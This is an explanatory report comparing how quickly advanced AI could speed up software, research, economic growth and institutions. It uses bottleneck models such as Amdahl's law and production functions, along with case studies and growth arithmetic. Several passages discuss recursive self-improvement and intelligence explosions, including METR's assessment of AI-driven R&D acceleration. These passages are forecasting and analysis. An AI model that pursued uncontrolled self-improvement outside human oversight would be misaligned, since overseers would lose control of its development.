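# How fast advanced AI could change the physical world, the economy and institutions compared with software and information

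## What is being compared and how speed is measured

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could change software, medicine, industry and government at very different speeds, because a good idea has to pass through different steps in each before anyone benefits. Suppose an AI system works out three ways to keep patients from receiving a dangerous combination of drugs. The first is a new check in the software that doctors use to prescribe, which the company that maintains the software can release to every customer within an hour. The second is a new molecule that does the same job as one of the drugs without the interaction, which has to be tested in trials where volunteers take it and researchers wait to see what happens. The third is a legal duty on pharmacists to refuse certain prescriptions, which a legislature has to pass as a statute if no official has the power to impose it. The AI system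 might need only an afternoon of computing for any of the three, and the rest of the time goes on steps that thinking alone can't complete, such as running trials and passing laws.

People dispute how much of that remaining time a far more capable AI could remove. Those who expect the physical world to change within a few years and those who expect it to take decades often agree about software but disagree about nearly everything that follows from it, partly because they use the word "fast" for different quantities.

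### Four kinds of system

An information system, such as a web browser or an AI model, is anything whose working parts are data and code, so people can copy a change to it at almost no cost. A physical system, such as a power station or a patient's liver, changes only when somebody or something moves, builds or grows matter, or when matter wears out. An economic system consists of firms, workers, investors and customers, and it changes when enough of them alter what they make, buy or pay for. Each party decides separately, so nobody can copy a change into the system. An institution is a lasting set of rules together with the bodies that apply them, such as a court, a regulator or a legislature. It changes through procedures set out in its rules, sometimes with fixed waiting periods.

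Most things people care about fall under more than one of these headings. A hospital's records system, for example, falls under all four. Its software and patient files are information, while its servers, cabling and ward terminals are physical. The supplier's contract, the hospital's budget and the staff who must learn to use the system belong to the economy. Privacy law and the rules on who may sign a medical order are institutional.

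Suppose the supplier adds an AI tool that drafts the letters patients take home on discharge. The code could arrive overnight, but if the wards have too few terminals, somebody has to order and install more. Doctors save time only when they stop writing the letters themselves, and the hospital gains only when it uses the freed hours for something else. If the rules require a doctor to read and sign each letter, the doctor's reading speed limits the whole process until someone changes the rules. So the division works better for the steps of a change than for whole objects. Its categories overlap, since all software runs on manufactured chips, but it helps to locate a delay.

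### Four measures of speed

The time to a first working example lasts until something has been shown to work once, such as a proof, a cured patient or a reactor that delivers power. The time to wide use lasts until most of the people or firms that could benefit from the advance are using it. A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity, such as a country's output, rises each year. Total change over a period is the level at the end compared with the level at the start.

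A recent result in mathematics shows how large the gap can be between a first working example and everything that follows. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He worked with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Certification took one day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools matched the theorem to the accepted statement of the hypothesis, and several separate programs checked the proof.

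The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution, but its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance among mathematicians and a wait of at least two years after publication, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. The institute has not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize, and its president, Martin Bridson, has pointed out that the rules predate AI of this kind. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports the Oxford mathematician James Maynard's view that no human yet fully understands the proof. So a first working example exists and computers have checked it, but human understanding and formal recognition lag behind. The proof has not affected economic growth so far, because the hypothesis has no immediate practical applications.

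*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models under human review, distinguishes between when AI gains a capability, when organisations deploy it and when society changes as a result. It cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave median dates of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues interpret the later date as including economic deployment as well as capability. But the 69-year gap is at best a rough estimate of deployment time, because different wordings of a question about the same milestone can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years.

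Growth rates and total change are easier to connect, because a formula links them. If a quantity becomes $R$ times as large over $T$ years, its average annual growth rate is

$$g = R^{1/T} - 1$$

and its doubling time, the period in which it becomes twice as large, is $\ln 2 / \ln(1+g)$. The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, advise people to begin with the level. How much richer will a country be in 15 years? Anyone who answers "twice as rich", which sounds like a great deal, has predicted growth of 4.7% a year. "Ten times as rich" means 16.6% a year, and an economy that doubles every year grows at 100%. The table extends the same arithmetic to other rates.

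| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after 15 years | Size after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 4.5 years | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 times | about 2,600 times |
| 100% | 1 year | about 33,000 times | about 1 billion times |

Growth in advanced economies is now around 2%, and Moll and Imas note that it would not rise suddenly. If it stays at 2% for the first five years, the economy has to grow by 6.1% in each of the next ten to double by year 15.

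Annual growth also depends on how long an invention takes to reach wide use. Suppose an invention raises a country's output by 5% once every firm has adopted it. If adoption takes one year, growth rises by about five percentage points for that year and then falls back. If it takes twenty years, growth rises by about a quarter of a point a year. After twenty years the total change is the same in both cases, but the annual growth figures would show a boom in the first and almost nothing in the second.

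### AGI, superintelligence and AI in late 2026

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the cognitive work people do, at a competitive cost, but more precise definitions vary. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, require performance above at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Sarma and colleagues require human-level performance on most economically valuable work, much of which is physical. The choice of definition greatly affects what a prediction about the physical world means. For example, the prediction that factories will transform within two years of AGI is a much weaker claim if the definition of AGI already includes capable robots.

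Superintelligence is AI far better than the best human experts at nearly all cognitive work. An intelligence explosion, which many writers call recursive self-improvement, is rapid growth in AI capability that occurs because AI does the research that improves it. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) lists three separate predictions: AI will soon automate most AI research, superintelligence will quickly follow, and the world will change radically very shortly after that. A person can accept the first two predictions and reject the third.

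There is some evidence that AI already speeds up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, examined Anthropic's work in October 2026. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models improved on certain tasks about twice as fast in 2026 as in previous years, and that greater use of AI in research and development could account for about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this estimate properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. A doubled pace is also not yet an explosion, in which each gain in speed would have to bring about further gains.

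As of late 2026, AI systems are strongest at work whose results a computer can check. They have found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software, and Williams estimates that the length of software task the best systems complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs, has doubled every three to four months since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November update of such measurements. The systems did worse on tasks in the update that call for judgment. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed useful, and the models fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Figures from everyday research work also show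 fast improvement, but from a lower base. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the company's agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step work with software tools, went from completing 23% to 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success rates in October ranged from 79% for monitoring the training of a model to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that benchmarks badly overstate the length of task AI can handle in real work, and that the gap is widening. His conclusion may not hold across the industry, because he uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable detail.

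### A century in a decade

Many later discussions of speed refer to a thought experiment in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask the reader to imagine the discoveries, inventions and conflicts of 1925 to 2025 all happening in the ten years after 1925. In this version, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925 and astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. The first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis is over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

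If everything accelerated by the same factor, people would live through the same history without noticing a difference. But human thought, conversation and learning are hard to speed up, so MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a second version of their thought experiment, in which technology advances at its historical pace but people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions with fixed schedules would also struggle to keep up. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration must announce an advisory committee meeting at least 15 days ahead. Its meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech covid vaccine came almost a month after the company announced its trial results, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest the notice rule as a possible reason. If technology moved ten times as fast, it would advance as much during a 15-day notice period as it does in 150 days today.

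MacAskill and Moorhouse then turn the experiment into a forecast that advanced AI will probably produce a hundred years' worth of technological development in less than ten. They begin with research effort, which for humans grows by less than 5% a year worldwide. They calculate that, on the trends of early 2025, efficiency gains let a given stock of chips run about ten times as many AI systems of a given ability each year, and the computing power available to run them grows about 2.5 times. Together, these multiply AI research effort by 25 each year. While AI contributes little to research, this growth hardly affects the total of human and AI effort. Once AI effort equals human effort, one more year on the same trend makes the total about thirteen times as large.

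That is growth in an input, and thirteen times as much thinking need not produce thirteen times the results. The paper says the gains would be uneven, larger in mathematics, computer science and computational biology than in particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. The "century" is therefore an average across fields, some of which might advance by two centuries and others by twenty years. It is also mostly a claim about first working examples, since the paper counts new technologies, feats of engineering, scientific breakthroughs and other intellectual advances as progress. Laboratories could produce a century's worth of those by 2036 while most people still lived in the houses and used the roads of 2026. A hundred years of growth at 2% a year makes an economy 7.2 times as large. If output kept pace with invention, the economy would grow that much in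 ten years, or by about 22% a year.

In the fastest forecasts, large physical changes come within a few years of AGI. On this view, an intelligence explosion soon produces superintelligence, which then finds ways around most of the delays that slow people down. Williams reports that many people who work on AI and AI safety hold some version of this view, and he finds their arguments persuasive enough that sceptics must accept they could be right.

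MacAskill and Moorhouse's compressed decade depends less on AI avoiding delays. Slow experiments and human decisions still take time, but research effort grows so much that much progress still happens. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that progress in biology and medicine could be similarly compressed, after allowing for factors that limit what intelligence can achieve by itself.

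Other writers expect the main changes to take several decades, largely because earlier technologies such as electricity spread that slowly. The sceptics Williams sympathises with accept that AI capability is rising fast, and their strongest arguments are about the speed and scale of change more than its direction. Moll and Imas believe that an explosion in capabilities has already begun, but they still consider economic growth of 4–5% a year a much more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years than anything above 10%. At that rate an economy doubles in about 15 years, compared with 35 at today's 2%. Moll and Imas may therefore differ from MacAskill and Moorhouse partly because they use different measures, since a century's worth of inventions and a doubling of output could both happen in the same 15 years.

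## Why more intelligence speeds some work more than other work

Whether a century of invention could fit into ten years depends partly on what invention needs besides thought. *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei's 2024 essay on the good that AI could do, introduces the term "marginal returns to intelligence" for the extra progress a task makes when the minds working on it become somewhat smarter or more numerous. The essay's example is an air force, which needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots achieves little once every plane has one. Planes and pilots are complements, meaning each is worth more when there is more of the other. Whichever runs short becomes the bottleneck, the input that limits the result however plentiful the others are.

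Amodei imagines a world with millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. He doubts both that such a system would transform everything within days and that it would add very little. He guesses that five factors would limit what it could do.

### Amodei's five limiting factors

Many experiments depend on physical processes that more intelligence doesn't speed up. Bacteria take days to grow in a dish, and animal experiments take months. These waits add up when each experiment depends on the result of the last. Amodei thinks that AI-driven research might work out within five to ten years how to double the human lifespan, but he concedes that nobody may know by then whether it has succeeded, presumably because people would first have to live that long.

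Some problems lack data. Particle physicists have a wide range of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. If two theories predict the same reading in every experiment anyone has run, reasoning about those readings can't show which is right. Smarter physicists could still help by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

Other problems are intrinsically complex. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies moving under one another's gravity, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day. Ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand, so measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days, and measuring it a million times more precisely extends it by about twenty.

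People disagree about how much of the world behaves like this. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that in many areas trained people already predict almost as well as is possible, and they expect that AI will not do meaningfully better at forecasting elections. Noah Smith replies on his economics blog Noahpinion that some things may only look unpredictable because their patterns are too complicated for a person to hold in mind. Researchers spent decades looking for simple laws of conversation with little success, but language models still learned to converse. Smith suggests that plasmas, turbulence or economies might have similar patterns, though language is his only example so far.

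Human constraints also slow work, including legal requirements for clinical trials, how slowly people change their habits, and the behaviour of governments. Amodei cites nuclear power, supersonic flight and even lifts as technologies that worked but achieved less than they could have because of regulation or misplaced fear. An AI system might design a faster trial but still have to wait for permission to run it. Amodei assumes that an AI with good values would not break the law to avoid the wait.

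Physical laws are the last factor limiting how much intelligence can speed up work. A radio signal takes at least three minutes to reach Mars, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, which limits how much computing fits into a given space.

Amodei regards only physical laws as absolute limits. Given enough time, researchers might learn from cells in a dish what they now have to learn from live animals, or persuade a government to simplify its trial rules. He therefore expects the other factors to constrain AI heavily at first and less later. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* thinks he still gives these limits too much weight, because it is hard to be confident that there is no way around a bottleneck.

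### How slow steps limit the whole

Amodei's list names things that could hold up a project but leaves open by how much. A formula called Amdahl's law, which comes from a 1967 paper on parallel computing, gives a first estimate. Suppose a project takes time $T$, and AI does a share $s$ of it $k$ times faster. The accelerated part now takes $sT/k$ and the rest still takes $(1-s)T$, so the project as a whole speeds up by

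$$\frac{T}{(1-s)T + sT/k} = \frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

A project might take 100 weeks, with 80 spent on design and analysis and 20 spent waiting for a laboratory to process samples. If AI does the design and analysis 100 times faster, that work takes 0.8 weeks and the whole project takes 20.8, which is about 4.8 times faster than before. An AI ten times faster again would raise the overall speed-up only to 4.98, and no AI could raise it above 5 without shortening the laboratory's 20 weeks.

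The share $s$ is a share of elapsed time, which can differ greatly from the share of hours worked. Suppose a biologist spends 90 hours designing a study of ageing in mice and analysing the results, and another 10 hours handling the animals. The study lasts 50 weeks, and for 45 of them the mice simply get older. Thinking takes up only 10% of the elapsed time, so AI could make the study at most 1.1 times faster, even though it would save the biologist most of the work. Using the share of hours worked, which is 90%, would wrongly put the limit at ten times. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, makes a similar calculation for a project in which reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of the time. Doing both a hundred times faster shortens the project by less than 5%.

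Past timelines can overstate how long research has to take, because they include years when nobody had the right idea. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but Amodei points out that it took another 25 years for anyone to realise it could be used to edit genes. Little of that time was spent waiting for necessary experiments to finish, so better thinkers might have removed most of the delay, even though the laboratory work was slow.

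When steps run in parallel, speeding one up shortens the project only if that step is on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. Suppose a company runs an 18-month drug trial and spends 12 months building a production line at the same time. Finishing the line in one month saves no time, because the company still has to wait for the trial. Shortening the trial to six months saves only six months, because the company then has to wait for the line. The share $s$ should therefore count only time on the critical path, and anyone using the formula has to check whether the path has changed.

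Extra copies of an AI system help with work that people can divide. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) treats AI agents as the processors in Amdahl's law. Agents can share the routine parts of a project, but one person still has to think through the new parts in order, so adding agents does not shorten those parts. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that in research, two copies of the same blueprint are worth no more than one, so more researchers speed up progress only as far as they can find different useful things to do at the same time.

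But copies of an AI can work on many projects at once. A thousand five-year trials running at the same time produce a thousand results after five years, provided there are enough clinics and volunteers. Amodei relies on this when he argues that AI could make major discoveries in biology at least ten times as frequent. He thinks many of these discoveries, perhaps most, don't depend on one another. AI could therefore greatly increase the number of results per decade without shortening the wait for any one of them.

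### What happens when freed workers move

Amdahl's law assumes that the slow steps stay as slow as before. In practice, a laboratory that no longer needs people to analyse data can often put them to work on experiments. Economists study such choices with a production function, a formula for how inputs combine into output. A common version is

$$Y = \left[s\,A^{\theta} + (1-s)\,B^{\theta}\right]^{1/\theta}$$

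Here $Y$ is output, $A$ is the work that AI can speed up and $B$ is everything else, and all three equal 1 at the start. The number $\theta$ sets the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma = 1/(1-\theta)$, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity is below one, the scarce input limits output. If it is one or more, increasing $A$ can raise output without limit even if $B$ never changes.

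At an elasticity of one half, $\theta$ equals −1. Multiplying $A$ by $k$ and leaving $B$ alone then gives $1/((1-s)+s/k)$, which is Amdahl's law again and approaches $1/(1-s)$ as $k$ grows.

The gain is larger if the workers AI replaces can move to the remaining work. An institute might have 80 people who analyse data and 20 who run experiments. If AI takes over all the analysis and does it almost without limit, output rises fivefold even if the 80 analysts leave, because better analysis gets more out of each experiment. If the analysts all learn to run experiments instead, the institute also has five times as many experimenters, so output rises 25-fold and the limit becomes $1/(1-s)^2$.

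| Share of the work AI takes over | Limit if other inputs stay fixed | Limit if freed workers move to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 25 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

The larger numbers apply to output. They are little help in estimating how much sooner a single project could finish when its remaining step is waiting, for example for a mouse to age, because eighty extra experimenters cannot speed that up.

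Amdahl's law, which people cite in support of slow change, supports fast change just as well if the share of work that AI can't speed up is small. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guesses that perhaps 90% of the bottleneck in pure mathematics is deep thinking and routine mathematical labour, and concludes that a tenfold acceleration is plausible. Blekhman's example applies the law with a remaining share of 5%. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, is an extreme case. According to a comment in the discussion *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, its milestones for AI research can be read as requiring AI to surpass people at every relevant task, including any that would otherwise be the bottleneck. If so, human work would no longer slow the research, though experiments would still need time and computing power.

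The share of a project that AI can speed up also depends on what counts as finishing. AI can speed up almost all of a mathematical project that ends when a computer has checked the proof. But if the project ends with a prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, the two-year wait after publication soon becomes most of the total time.

Nobody has good figures for the share of work that must stay human, even in ordinary office work. The LessWrong post *AI's most important number has never been measured* explains that published estimates come from studies of how people spend their time now, which don't measure how small that share could be. Small errors in the share matter most when AI can do nearly everything, because a share of 1% allows ten times the speed-up of a share of 10%.

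In biomedical research, a small share of time that AI cannot shorten can greatly limit the total speed-up, even under very optimistic assumptions about the rest. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) draws on optimistic scenarios in which AI makes cognitive tasks at most about 100 times faster and physical tasks at most about 25 times faster. At those rates, a project that divided its time equally between the two would become 40 times faster. If a tenth of its original time were a wait that AI could not shorten, and the rest were still divided equally, the project would become only about eight times faster.

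### Jones's model of AI in research

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, has developed the most complete version of this reasoning for research. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) treats research as a large set of tasks, such as choosing a question, running an experiment and analysing the data, and works out how much progress a fixed budget buys. His answer depends on the share of tasks that machines can do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strongly the weakest tasks hold back the rest. He represents the strength of these bottlenecks with $\theta$, which he usually sets to −1. He also assumes that research teams move their money to wherever it helps most, so his limits are squared, like those in the right-hand column above.

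Machines, buildings and materials account for roughly a third of research spending in the United States and other rich countries. If all of these became infinitely productive at what they already do, Jones calculates that progress would be only 2.25 times as fast. But AI can't replace a telescope or a particle accelerator. If it improved half of the tasks that machines and materials now perform, progress would be at most 1.44 times as fast.

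Much larger gains require AI to take over work that people do now. If people keep a fraction $\rho$ of their present tasks and machines become infinitely productive at everything else, Jones's limit is

$$\left(\frac{1}{\tfrac{2}{3}\rho}\right)^{2}$$

where two thirds is labour's share of research spending at the start. If AI takes over a quarter of human tasks, progress becomes at most four times as fast. If it takes over 90%, the limit is 225. To make research ten times as fast, AI has to take over about half of what human researchers do, however brilliant it is at the tasks it performs.

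Jones expects AI to speed up pure mathematics and software design enormously, because nearly all of the work is thinking. He expects a much smaller speedup in drug development and particle physics, where experiments are a large part of the work. He gives no measured task shares, so the next table uses his two examples with assumed values. AI can take over 90% of human tasks in mathematics and 25% in drug development, and in both fields machines initially perform half of all tasks and account for a third of spending.

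| Productivity of machines compared with today | Speed of progress in mathematics | Speed of progress in drug development |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2.0 times | 1.2 times |
| 10 times | 14 times | 2.5 times |
| 100 times | 59 times | 3.4 times |
| Unlimited | 225 times | 4 times |

Raising the machines' productivity gain from 10 times to 100 times makes mathematics about four times faster, but drug development only a third faster. If AI automated half the human tasks in drug development instead of a quarter, the maximum speedup would rise from 4 times to 9 times.

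The real gap between the two fields could be wider. The model measures progress per dollar, and a larger budget does not shorten a trial that must follow patients for three years. "Machines" also includes centrifuges and microscopes, which better AI software would not make a hundred times as productive. The table shows only the initial jump in speed. Jones notes that progress tends to get harder as a field advances, so the long-run gain for outcomes such as economic growth would probably be smaller.

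Better measurements could replace the invented shares. Jones proposes dividing a field's work into small tasks and recording which ones AI can do more cheaply than people. PaperBench, a 2025 test, did part of this for machine learning by splitting the replication of 20 papers into 8,316 tasks. The best AI system at the time completed 21% of them. AI has improved a lot since, but no comparable test covers a whole drug programme.

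There is more evidence about the strength of bottlenecks. In 2019, Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor studied hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found complementarity in all of them, with a typical elasticity of about one half. But they estimated how the abilities of people on a team combine, which may differ from how people combine with AI. Jones also notes that his computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, and that his economics research depends on such calculations. If tasks in economics could easily replace one another, such a large improvement in one of them should have transformed the field, but it hasn't. This is a good reason to doubt that the elasticity is high, but we can't use it to tell whether it is, for example, 0.3 or 0.7.

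### Körding and Marinescu's intelligence saturation

In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), the neuroscientist Konrad Körding and the labour economist Ioana Marinescu apply the idea of complements to a whole economy, which they divide into two sectors. The intelligence sector covers whatever people could do remotely, such as writing software or planning deliveries. The physical sector covers work that needs a body in a particular place, such as surgery, classroom teaching and bricklaying. Workers move between the sectors until both pay the same wage. The outputs of the two sectors combine with an elasticity of substitution of 0.6.

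Because that number is below one, intelligence saturates. If physical output stays the same, each further increase in AI adds less to total output, which approaches a ceiling. Kording, in *Intelligence saturation*, compares this to a baseball player whose brain becomes infinitely clever. The player would swing at exactly the right moment but still miss balls that were too fast or too far away.

The ceiling can still be high. If both sectors' outputs equal 1 at the start, the paper's baseline settings put it at about 11 times initial output. An economy that came close to that in 15 years would grow by about 17% a year, far above what most economists expect. The ceiling depends heavily on the weight of the physical sector. Kording and Marinescu set this weight at 0.2 to illustrate a particular pattern in wages and did not estimate it from data. The other weights they try, 0.35 and 0.1, give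 ceilings of about 5 and 32 times initial output. Their model therefore gives more support to the claim that AI alone cannot produce endless growth than to their stronger claim that AI would leave the overall dynamics of growth much as they are.

In the model, automating intelligence tasks affects wages in two opposing ways. It raises the intelligence sector's output, which makes physical work more valuable and pushes wages up. It also moves displaced workers into the physical sector, where they share a limited stock of tools and buildings, which pushes wages down. In the baseline simulation, which holds the amount of AI and physical capital fixed, wages rise, then fall as automation nears completion. Wages can fall only if the share of workers in intelligence jobs shrinks, so a decline in that share would be an early warning.

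The fall in wages disappears when the simulation also lets AI capital grow. If AI capital doubles every six months and automation of intelligence work takes five years, wages rise quickly and then level off. If it doubles every two years, wages rise more slowly but still do not fall. If physical and intelligence output can easily replace each other (an elasticity of substitution of 1.33), with the same two-year doubling, wages drop before automation is complete and then grow without limit. Easy substitution is therefore good for output but can hurt workers for a time. More physical capital raises wages because workers who move into physical work have more to work with.

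### Whether physical and cognitive work stay complements

Jones's limits and Körding and Marinescu's ceiling both require an elasticity below one. Nobody has directly measured the elasticity between physical and intelligence output. Körding and Marinescu took their value from estimates of how easily capital replaces labour in American manufacturing, reasoning that capital is more like a physical input and labour more like an intelligence input. That is a weak basis for the value, since factory workers also lift, carry and assemble things.

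The other evidence fits complementarity but does not establish it. Information technology added at most about one percentage point to annual growth at its peak in the 1990s and 2000s, even though computing became vastly cheaper. In a 2024 survey, American workers who used generative AI said it saved them 5.4% of their time, or 1.4% averaged over the whole workforce. Slow adoption or tools that handled only a small share of tasks could explain both findings. Remote schooling during the pandemic is a more direct test because it replaced physical presence with a screen. School districts that taught remotely had significantly worse results, so the screen was a poor substitute, although some learning continued.

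Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* argues that remote work can replace other work quite easily. On that assumption, automating all remote work would double the economy in the most conservative scenario and grow it more than tenfold in an optimistic one, which the author considers more likely.

Evidence from today's economy may exaggerate how far such replacement can go. A company can easily replace half its business trips with video calls, which suggests a high elasticity, but it can't replace its plumbing with software. In the production functions above, the elasticity is the same whether AI is twice as plentiful as now or a million times as plentiful. If firms make the easy replacements first, the elasticity could start above one and later fall below it.

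Over longer periods, technology could also turn some physical work into intelligence work. For example, researchers no longer need an experiment once a simulation can reliably answer the same question. Kording and Marinescu accept that technology might convert enough tasks in this way for AI's contribution to keep growing.

A reader's comment on Kording's post argues that if poor software is the main thing holding robots back, better AI would speed up physical work almost as much as office work. Kording and Marinescu instead assume in their model that machines cannot profitably replace workers in the physical sector, because robots get cheaper much more slowly than AI does. If that changes, they suggest redrawing the boundary between work that machines can do and work that still needs people. The model's ceiling would then depend on how much human work was left and on the land, materials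 and energy the machines needed.

Spending patterns could help show whether physical and cognitive work are complements or substitutes. If they are complements, cheaper AI should raise the share of spending that goes to physical goods and services, because those remain scarce. If they are substitutes, that share should fall as people buy more of what AI can supply. The current data-centre boom would confuse the comparison, because it counts as physical construction but exists to produce more intelligence.

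## Software and information

Software has the fewest slow steps of any field that AI might speed up. People and AI systems improve it by trying something, observing the result and revising, and the time each round takes is called the cycle time. An AI system fixing a fault in a shopping website might write a change in one minute, and a computer might then test it in five. At six minutes a round, the AI could complete 240 rounds in a day, whereas one round of a study of ageing in mice can take 50 weeks.

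The automatic tests matter as much as the fast writing. If each attempt has a chance $p$ of being right, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent attempts is right is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

An AI that is right only 1% of the time therefore has a 91% chance of fixing the fault within a day. If a person had to spend half an hour checking each attempt, an eight-hour day would allow 16 attempts and the chance would fall to 15%. Both figures assume that the check never makes mistakes. If the tests also passed 1% of the wrong attempts, about half of the attempts that passed would be wrong, no matter how fast the AI worked.

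A change that passes can then reach every user almost at once. The company running a website replaces the code on its own servers, and visitors get the new version when they next open a page.

### Two kinds of work that computers can check

Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In July 2026 he published an account of using AI to port it (porting means rewriting a program for a different language or system without changing its behaviour). The port covered 535,496 lines in 11 days, or nearly 49,000 lines a day. One person reading 500 lines an hour would need about 1,070 hours to read it all, so the project depended on automated checks.

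A port is unusually easy to check because the old program defines the right answer, so developers can give both versions the same input and compare the output. Bun's JavaScript tests can also run on either version without changes. But tests cover only the situations somebody thought to include, so a port can pass them all and still fail on an unusual input. Nobody had to decide what Bun should do, either, which can take up much of the time on a new product. Sumner also has an interest in the result, because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025.

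Mathematicians can get a stronger check than a test suite by writing a proof in Lean, which tests every step against fixed rules of logic. A proof that passes holds for every case the theorem covers, however long the proof is. People still have to confirm that the theorem written in Lean is the one they meant, but the theorem is far shorter than the proof. Neither check shows whether a theorem is interesting or a program is useful.

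### From more code to better software

Studies of developers suggest that much of the speed gained in writing code is lost before developers deliver something people want. He and colleagues (July 2026) studied 802 developers and found that pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) were at 2.09 times their baseline rate. A pull request can be a one-line correction or a month's work, so the figure measures how often developers proposed changes but not how much those changes achieved.

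Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases, the versions that developers publish for others to use, by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. Releases may have risen less than coding activity because coding is only part of the work. Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of how large a part. If coding originally took about 36% of the time, making it 2.8 times faster and changing nothing else would make releases 1.3 times as frequent. Even infinitely fast coding would then make them only about 1.6 times as frequent. The real share could be different, since 180% is the top of the range and some of the extra activity may have been low-value code.

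Downloads are limited by how much time users have and how many problems they need software to solve. If a developer releases a second good calendar app, the two apps may split the same users. Download counts can also miss real gains, such as when an existing program becomes more reliable or a company writes software for its own staff. So the study is better evidence that faster coding doesn't lead directly to more use than that the extra code was worthless.

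Anthropic's own figures have a similar weakness. In the second quarter of 2026, its engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day as before, but the company's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. The number of lines can grow without any new features if the same feature now takes more code.

The economist Robin Hanson would expect total pay for programmers to have risen if AI had made them much more productive, but he points out on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that it has not noticeably done so. A reader replies that the benefits of AI agents became obvious to many engineers only about a year ago, so most companies have not yet accounted for them in an annual review or hiring plan. Another reader imagines using AI to rewrite a shared library so that it runs three times faster. Colleagues might still reject the change, because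 they would have to understand and trust it before building on it. Better tests could shorten that step, but somebody would first have to trust the tests.

### The feedback loop in AI research

AI research is the hardest case to judge because progress there could speed up further progress. When researchers find more efficient algorithms, they can train a more capable model on the same chips, and that model then helps them find the next algorithms. Whether each round takes less time than the last depends on how much the model helps and how much harder the next improvement is to find.

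Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power. In their model it requires

$$r \times e \times c > 1$$

where $r$ is the return to research, $e$ is how strongly research effort responds to AI capability, and $c$ is how strongly capability responds to more efficient algorithms. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

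In their rough calibration, algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both tripled each year, so $r$ is about 1. Research effort must therefore double each time efficiency doubles, or the next doubling will take longer. Since $c$ is about 6.5, a doubling of efficiency corresponds to about 4.5 index points, so each point must raise research effort by at least about 15%.

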